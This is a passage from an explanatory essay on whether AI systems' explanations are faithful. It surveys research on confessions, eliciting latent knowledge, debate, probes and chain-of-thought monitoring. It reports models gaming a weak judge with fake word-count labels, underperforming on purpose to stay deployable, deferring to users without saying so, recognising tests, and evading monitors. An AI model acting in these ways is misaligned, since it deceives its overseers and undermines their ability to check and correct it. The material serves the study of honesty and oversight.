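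The judges were right 45.0 percent of the time without prose, 47.9 percent with the right explanation and 45.8 percent with the wrong one, differences that could easily be chance. Their average confidence was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with the wrong one. The right explanation clearly raised confidence. The wrong one had a borderline effect (p = 0.051), and the study found no clear difference in confidence between the two explanations. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the mere presence of explanatory text makes judges more confident.

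The judges were the same two language models that had written the explanations, so the result may not hold for people. It still matters for training, because reward models are usually language models too.

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the forecasting system's records of past electricity use, which made its forecasts unreliable. Judges recognized 30 percent of the bad forecasts when they had no prose to read, but only 15 percent when they did. The prose described what the system had relied on, but didn't mention that the data looked wrong for the season. This resembles the honest mistake with the faulty gauge, except that here the explanation made the judges less likely to find the fault.

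In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) had 50 people choose a route on a map that showed travel times. An AI system then recommended another route, usually a longer one, and the participants chose again. The researchers imagined a shopkeeper who pays for such recommendations to bring traffic past his shop.

| How the system supported its recommendation | How often people switched |
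|---|---|
| Long, truthful text about topography, traffic lights and so on | Over 43% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% |
| Flattery about the person's taste | 18% |
| General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| No explanation, only a table of routes ranked by speed | 10.7% |

Eighty-eight percent of the participants switched at least once. At the end, when the researchers offered to install one of the systems in their cars, the same share accepted.

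The two most successful explanations contained no false statements about the routes. One overwhelmed the reader with irrelevant facts, and the other left out the better routes, much as a half-truth does. The comparison with the last row is imperfect because its table also made the fastest route easier to spot. The choices were also trivial, as in the experiment with switched photographs, so people may resist more when a detour has real consequences for them.

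### Explanations that suit the owner

The people who deploy a system can also select explanations for their appeal. A lender that favours men would benefit from an explanation that makes it look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name and wrote a program, LaundryML, to show how easy it is. The program searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate the lender's system, and looks for the lowest value of

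(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the system give different outputs. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. K is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. The lender chooses β, the weight it gives to looking fair.

Suppose the system approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the program is comparing two lists of the same length:

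| List | Disagreement with the system | Men approved | Women approved | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest imitation | 4% | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Laundered | 8% | 52 | 48 | 0.04 |

If β is 0, the closest imitation scores highest, by 0.04 to 0.08. If β is 0.5, the laundered list scores highest, by 0.06 to 0.12. The lender can then show an auditor rules that treat men and women almost equally and match 92 percent of its decisions, but the 16 decisions they don't match are the ones that would have revealed the unequal treatment.

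Aïvodji and colleagues tried the program on census records and on criminal records from Florida. It found lists that agreed closely with an unfair system but were considerably fairer. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that laundered rules also worked for people outside the group they were built to explain and could transfer to other systems, so an auditor can't count on new cases to expose them.

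A firm can also get a flattering explanation by choosing among standard methods. LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same decision, so a firm could run both and publish the result it prefers. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, describes a grey area between accident and fraud in which people knowingly ignore or exploit the weaknesses of these methods. A good name for this is *explanation hacking*, a term the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use in their work on recourse advice.

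Lenders in the United States have a similar choice between the two accepted ways of ranking reasons for a refusal, which can put different factors first. A lender could rank the reasons for its past refusals both ways and adopt the method that avoids an awkward factor. An auditor who checked the refusal letters one by one would find that each followed an accepted method correctly, so she would have to ask how the lender chose the method to find the problem.

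### Rewarding prediction

A reward could instead depend on whether an explanation helps someone predict the system. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained large language models this way:

1. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and run the model with and without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts what the model answers without the cue.
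3. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator gets it right.
4. They train the model towards the chains of thought that led to correct predictions and away from those that didn't.

They repeat this for up to six rounds. A model can't succeed by blaming the professor every time, because the simulator will then make mistakes on questions where the professor had no influence.

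On a standard test of general knowledge, the method raised the simulator's score with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 35 points. The score is the G-mean, which combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

G-mean = √(share caught × share cleared)

On another test, which asked whether one sentence implies another, the simulator detected 12 percent of influenced answers before training and 87 percent after, with false alarms below 3 percent. If false alarms were exactly 3 percent, the G-mean would rise from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92.

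In one question, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt suggested that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion and gave the same answer, but never said that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable but that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view. It still deferred to the user because training rewarded it for disclosing an influence, not for resisting it.

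Hase and Potts got much smaller gains, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, with ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than better explanations, since a simulator that saw only the answers improved as well. Training on planted cues did not help with ordinary changes, nor did training on ordinary changes help with planted cues.

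The gains also mostly did not carry over to cues against an answer, such as a note in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. For a large Qwen model, the G-mean rose from 34 to 72 percent with cues in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 percent with cues against one. Hase and Potts think this may be related to language models' known difficulty with negation.

If developers trained much harder on this reward, the model would learn to name a planted cue when it affected the answer and leave it out when it didn't. Its explanations would be accurate about the cue because developers run each question with and without it. The reward would separate honest simplifications from rationalizations for every kind of cue they had tested.

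With other changes, the result would depend on which cases the developers chose. Summary C would earn a high reward on the 100 real bridges, where age and cracks usually go together, and a negative one on the four altered bridges. Developers who trained only on real records could inadvertently teach the system to give age as the reason.

The reward also doesn't limit length, and longer explanations can give the simulator more information. When Hase and Potts relied on trial and error without the rewriting step, the average chain of thought grew from 137 to 187 words. With rewriting, its length stayed about the same. Under enough pressure from the reward, the model might list all its likely answers, which would help the simulator predict them without giving any reasons for them.

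The model could also simplify its decisions to match its explanations. This might improve a loan system, since customers could understand its decisions. But a system that reads medical scans could end up ignoring evidence that is hard to put into words. Hase and Potts measured a small loss of accuracy, usually 1 to 2 points, but they did not apply the reward this strongly.

### Rewarding admission

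Developers could try to avoid these side effects by rewarding only correct answers, not explanations. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that honesty then depends largely on chance. They took a small model that already tended to admit its failures and trained 20 versions of it on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The versions solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures.

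Half of the versions admitted more failures than the original model and half admitted fewer, so training did not push steadily towards concealment. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only tiny rounding errors, produced admission rates anywhere from 19 to 85 percent. The outcome was so unpredictable that testing one version for honesty would reveal little about the next.

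Researchers at OpenAI, including Manas Joglekar, have tried rewarding models directly for admitting misbehavior, with a method they call *confessions*. According to *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model answers as usual, then writes a separate report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing any reward it gained by cheating.

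Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, not only of those with violations. The model would therefore have hidden about 9 percent of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, or 22 percent if it did so in a fifth of them.

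In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect a model to confess even to a judge it could fool. If the model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the judge, cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might still fool the judge half of the time. But the model can easily point to the trick, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half of the time, confessing earns more reward on average.

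One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. It also learned to admit this in its confessions, and their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent even though the same weak judge scored them.

Anyone can count the words in a sentence once a confession draws attention to it, but a model's reasons are harder to verify. If a model confessed that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, the judge would find nothing in the text to contradict it. Under strong pressure, the model would learn to admit violations that it could prove and to give whatever reasons the judge found believable, so for reasons, the confession reward would become an approval reward again.

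In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompt warned the model that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a motive to fail on purpose. Confessions in this test seemed to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not clearly say it had done so to stay below the limit. They also report that a monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of hints and similar factors from confessions than from chains of thought.

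A model may honestly answer the questions people ask but not mention things nobody thought to ask about. However, training a model to make one kind of admission can also make it more likely to make others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that was trained to admit factual mistakes when asked. When the researchers later gave it a hidden objective and questioned it, it tended to reveal the objective.

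A model can also confess to something it didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to habits such as inventing citations and promoting itself in 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent. A false confession that gives a discreditable reason is still a rationalization, and readers may be especially likely to believe it because people rarely invent reasons that make them look bad. A judge who only reads the confession can't catch a model that falsely blames a professor, but Hase and Potts can, by running the question again without him.

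## Checking a system that knows more than its examiners

Hase and Potts can rerun a question without the professor and catch a model that falsely attributes its answer to him, even if they know nothing about the subject. Scoring a reader's predictions requires just as little knowledge of the subject, so both tests could work on a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Checking whether a summary admits what it leaves out is harder, because somebody has to know what is missing, as researchers do when they have planted a hint.

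Even so, an examiner can only remove an input she can identify. Suppose the bridge system has learned from records of past failures that a faint pattern across forty sensors comes before a collapse, and engineers have no word for the pattern. Switching off one sensor at a time doesn't change the system's decision, and forty sensors form about a trillion groups, too many to test one by one. The nearest ordinary word is "vibration", so the summary lists vibration as the reason for the closure. A resident who believes it will expect the bridge to reopen when the vibration returns to normal, but it will stay shut. Her failed prediction shows that the summary is poor, but nobody has the words for a better one.

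Some revealing cases never come up in a test. If a special rule applies on one morning in a million, an inspector would have to watch about three million mornings for a 95 percent chance of seeing it apply, which would take more than 8,000 years on a single bridge. She could feed the system invented earthquake readings instead, but she can't be sure it would respond to a real earthquake the same way.

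A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully cleaned the exhaust only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Laboratory tests would have supported the summary "this car cleans its exhaust", however many were run. Language models sometimes recognize tests too. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the model remarking that a conversation looked like a test. An examiner who plants a hint may therefore learn only how the model treats hints that look planted.

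### Two reporters in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make powerful AI systems honest. Their example is a vault containing a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's doors and robot arms and predicts what the camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted pictures look good.

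Some plans lead to a good picture even though the diamond is stolen, for example because a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The *predictor*, the part of the system that makes the predictions, may well represent the screen, because the screen is what the camera will film. It would then have information about the theft that the people looking at the picture lack.

An obvious remedy is to train another part, a *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor knows into words. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the picture.

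| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief puts up a screen clumsily | A flicker, then the diamond | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief puts up a screen unnoticed | Diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

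People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get all three right. Adding the last case to the training data would make things worse, because the labelers would believe the picture and mark the translator's answer wrong.

A summary of reasons can go wrong in the same way if the reporter gives the reasons a person would expect instead of translating the ones that produced the output. When Claude explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it gave the explanation a human simulator would have given.

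Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a world where the proposal fails. The builder might favour simpler reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker then describes a predictor so complicated that translating it is harder than imitating a person.

The builder might instead hire someone to operate the vault and fool the observers. The operator knows what he did, so he can label those cases correctly. The breaker replies that a reporter can learn to imitate the operator, and will still be wrong about anything the predictor knows and the operator doesn't. If the builder gives people AI assistants to help them understand the vault, the breaker points out that working out what happened in human terms might take far more computing than training the predictor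 did.

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to be the builder. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. These are some of the main families of proposals, with the breaker's answers:

| Proposal | Why it should favour translation | How a human simulator gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Two worlds with the same picture can have different true answers | It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the picture |
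| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers carry useful information | It hides information in its phrasing, or in answers to questions that nobody can check |
| Penalize reading many of the predictor's internal numbers | A translator and a simulator need different ones | In some cases, fewer numbers are enough to work out what people will believe |
| Compress the internal state before the reporter reads it | The compression could throw away what a simulator needs | The compression itself can rely on a model of what people believe |

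Another proposal was to penalize a reporter during training if its answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose the thief makes ten attempts, putting up the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, and only the tenth is fast enough to fit between two frames of the camera. A direct translator would give almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. A human simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that the diamond was safe.

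ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its model of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so a perfect translator's answers would also change abruptly.

A prize meant that a proposal had survived every counterexample the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published up to then, not that it worked. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved "in the worst case" and says such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A breaker can invent any world as a counterexample, so the contest can't show how often real reporters would become human simulators. It does show that a developer can't tell which kind of reporter it has from good scores on checkable questions. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough, and that training would probably have to take account of the system's internal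 structure as well as its answers.

The Alignment Research Center's later, more mathematical paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is about estimates that treat things as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. The center calls formalizing these estimates an open problem central to its approach. It hopes they could explain why a network usually behaves as it does. A monitor could then flag an output produced in some other way, such as a picture of a diamond that came from a screen, without anyone having to put the difference into words.

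Even a perfect translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which the diamond's position is clear, but a direct translator for a reasonable predictor would still answer "yes" wherever the diamond is. This can happen when the predictor only has to predict what the camera shows. If someone permanently replaces the camera's feed with a simulation, the real diamond no longer affects those predictions, and the predictor may stop tracking it. Even an accurate translation of the predictor's internal state would then not reveal where the diamond is.

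### Asking follow-up questions

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that the most common way to investigate what a model knows is to ask it in some form. When a system gives reasons for an answer, examiners can ask further questions about those reasons. If the explanation faithfully summarizes longer reasoning, the system should be able to expand any part of it, whereas a made-up summary has no such reasoning behind it and ought to fail under questioning.

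The idea works well for summary C. If the resident asks how many points the bridge's age added, the system must either answer that age added none or give a false number. If it answers 20, she can ask whether a younger bridge would have stayed open. To stay consistent, the system must answer yes, because 54 minus 20 is 34. An inspector can test that claim with one run.

But the rerun exposed the lie, after her questions had turned a vague claim into a precise one. Without the rerun, she could go on asking about other points and other bridges, and a capable system could keep its story consistent by working out what would be true if age did count. People who lie under questioning often slip because they have to remember what they made up, but a program that can reread the whole conversation doesn't have this problem.

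A human simulator is especially hard to catch because all its answers fit the questioner's own picture of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with a model that always calculates what the person is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, it says yes. When asked for a superintelligent insight, it delights the questioner by telling him that people he already dislikes cause all the world's problems.

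Detectives question suspects separately, and an examiner can do the same with copies of a model. Suppose two people inventing a story separately would match on any given detail a quarter of the time. Their chance of matching on ten details would be about one in a million, so agreement would be strong evidence that the story is true. But copies of one model aren't independent, because they learned from the same text and tend to invent the same things. If copies of Claude were asked how they added 36 and 59, they might all say they carried the 1, whether or not they did. Disagreement between copies is therefore stronger evidence that an explanation is invented than agreement is that it's true.

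There is some evidence that follow-up questions help in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) measured how well a second model could detect facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, such as whether a hint had influenced it. Detection improved when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. The improvement came from this extra reasoning, which the monitor could compare with the facts the researchers knew. A loan applicant who sees only the reply to a second letter may not learn as much.

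### Letting another system do the questioning

Most people don't know what to ask a system that knows more than they do, but another system of equal ability might. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If one system bases its argument on a thousand sensor readings and has misread an important one, the other can point out the error, and the judge only has to check that reading. The proposal depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie.

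Debate has helped in experiments. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about stories they couldn't read, while language models that had read the stories argued for the two possible answers. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, which gave them some reliable evidence. But the judges would have understood the stories if they had read them, so the experiment doesn't show how debate would work if judges lacked the necessary concepts.

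A debate about whether the bridge should close also tests only the justification. To test the system's reasons, the debaters would have to argue about the system itself. The opponent of summary C would propose changing the age and running the system again, and the judge would need to be able to do that.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more serious weakness in 2020, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build an argument of many steps containing a mistake that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with the question of whether a large number is prime.

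Suppose the number is the product of two enormous primes. Debater A claims that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. All but one of these claims are true. Quick tests can show debater B that the number isn't prime, but the rules of this kind of debate make B choose one range to attack. To choose the right one, B would have to find a factor, which no known method can do in practice for large enough numbers. If B can only guess, it has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false claim. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves on to a range where A is right, and the judge sees A win.

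The paper's remedy is *prover-estimator debate*, which changes B's job. A, the prover, still breaks the problem into parts. B, the estimator, gives a probability for each part, and A then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. In the example, B can say that each range is 99.9 percent likely to contain no factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so A can't show that any of the estimates is wrong. Multiplying the 1,000 probabilities gives about 37 percent, so the judge has no good reason to believe that the number is prime. B can succeed without finding the mistake, as long as A, with similar computing power, can't tell B's estimates apart from the right ones.

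This can put honest debaters at a disadvantage. If the number really were prime and B couldn't tell, B would give the same 1,000 estimates and the judge would get the same 37 percent, even though all of A's claims were true. The paper's guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in many of their parts. Some true accounts are unstable. For example, 5,400 sensor readings of 0.01 points each closed the bridge with a score of 54. If every reading had been 10 percent lower, a difference of only 0.001 points each, the score would have been 48.6 and the bridge would have stayed open. An honest system might have no way to win a debate about that closure.

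### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess offers a rare chance to study a system that is much better than any person at something people understand well. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network. The overlap may be only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. It found concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers of the network, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the model's strength.

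Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it had considered and rejected, and looked for the simplest *v* that satisfies

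v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along the rejected one, so *v* picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of.

Most of the concepts this produces are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually chose a different move in positions involving the concept, and checked whether training it on a few examples improved its choices in new positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts could be expressed at least as well in terms of human games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

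Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

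Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25 percent of the puzzles to solving 47 percent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the experiment measured how well people could predict the system. The overall improvement is a gain of about 0.29 by the formula of Mayne and colleagues.

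The study is small and has no control group. The puzzles in the last phase were new, so some of the difference may come from their difficulty. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their results for the thirteen concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. Because of the filtering, the study shows that some of AlphaZero's concepts can be taught, but not what share of them.

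One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero's line also took the bishop to e3, but by way of g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade. It works here because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. With the pawn still on h7, White would be lost.

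Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends while improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that their descriptions may not capture the concept's depth, and they find it hard to see exactly what their examples have in common. The description could fit hundreds of ordinary games, so a grandmaster who read only that would probably have learned nothing from it. The grandmaster who studied the examples solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two afterward.

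A system can therefore help people predict it without putting its reasons into words, if they are close enough to its level to learn from examples. The third criterion can then be met even when no honest sentence is available. A loan applicant, however, doesn't have a world champion's expertise or hours to spend on each puzzle. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, suggested letting people question AlphaZero, so that a learner could ask about the move she expected instead of the one she was shown.

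### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, an examiner can sometimes check a result without relying on the summary. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against a small set of logical rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms, no matter how clever or alien its author was.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a Lean proof that answered a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Nat Sothanaphan then explained the proof in ordinary mathematical language so that people could follow it. Lean had checked the formal proof, but it can't check an explanation in English.

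A plain-language summary of a formal proof can misstate the result. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A system could therefore prove in one line that a − b is never negative for whole numbers a and b. The proof would be valid, but the summary "the difference between two whole numbers is never negative" would be false as readers understand it. Someone has to compare the summary with the formal statement, which can take expertise when the theorem has many definitions.

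A summary can also state the right result but describe a different argument from the one that was checked. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A formal proof would probably go step by step, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² to get (n + 1)². A summary might describe the proof as building a square from L-shaped layers of dots, each containing the next odd number. That argument is correct, but it isn't the one in the formal proof, so the summary is a rationalization. The mistake would matter if a reader tried to extend the method to another problem, or if the summary's version had a gap that the formal proof didn't.

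Examiners can catch some of these errors with the removal test, without understanding the proof. If a summary calls a lemma (an intermediate result) the key to the proof, they can delete the lemma and run Lean on the file again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the lemma had no part in it. This takes less work and is more certain than rerunning a language model fifty times, because Lean always gives the same verdict.

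Lean certifies a justification, not how the system found it. The system may have tried thousands of dead ends, and the proof file doesn't record why it tried the step that worked. Most people don't mind this for a theorem, but few decisions have a formal statement to check. For example, nobody has defined in Lean what makes a bridge unsafe, and a lender's refusal isn't a theorem that Lean could check.

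### Looking inside

When the outputs can't settle the matter, researchers can try to compare a summary with what happens inside the system, as ARC also suggested. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) tested this approach on language models trained to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers then fitted *linear probes*, simple formulas for reading one fact, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal numbers.

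On a standard measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones, the best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts. It recovered 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train it. The models had kept track of the right answer while giving the wrong one. The researchers knew all the answers, however, so this tests whether probes can extract knowledge that people already have. The results on harder questions are encouraging because an examiner has to train her probes on easy ones, but those questions are still far from asking about a pattern that no engineer has a word for.

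A probe can only look for something its maker has thought of. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, December 2025) describes a more flexible method: training a language model, called an oracle, to take in another model's internal numbers and answer questions about them in plain language. The oracle could report information that researchers had trained into a model, such as invented biographical facts, even when the prompt didn't contain it. It did at least as well as the best alternative method on three of the four main tests.

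An examiner could ask an oracle what a model was relying on and compare the answer with the model's own summary. This is useful because the oracle's training didn't reward it for making the model look reasonable. But the oracle is the kind of reporter Christiano and colleagues worried about. It learned from questions with known answers, so when it describes something unfamiliar it may say what a person would expect. Testing it on planted secrets rules out the simplest form of guessing, because nobody could guess an invented biography from a prompt that doesn't mention it. Reasons are harder to plant than facts, so researchers have fewer ways to check whether an oracle reports reasons correctly.

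Finding information inside a system also doesn't prove that the system used it. A probe for age would find that information in the bridge system's files and seem to confirm summary C. An internal reading is best treated as a lead to test by changing what it points to, as the researchers who studied Claude's addition did.

Because these methods are immature, developers still depend heavily on what models write. They say publicly that written reasoning is useful but should not be trusted without checking. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations called monitoring this reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. They warned that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, that further training could make the text less informative, and that future models might reason without writing anything. They asked developers to measure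 how well others can monitor their models and to publish the results. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

A Google DeepMind paper from the same month, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, suggests where written reasoning deserves more trust. If a task is so hard that a model can't do it without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to contain the reasoning it uses. The models in the paper's experiments needed substantial help to hide what they were doing on such tasks. If a model can do a task without writing anything down, the text can be a rationalization. Comparing a score of 54 with a limit of 50 takes no written reasoning, so the explanation need not include the real reason for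 closing the bridge.
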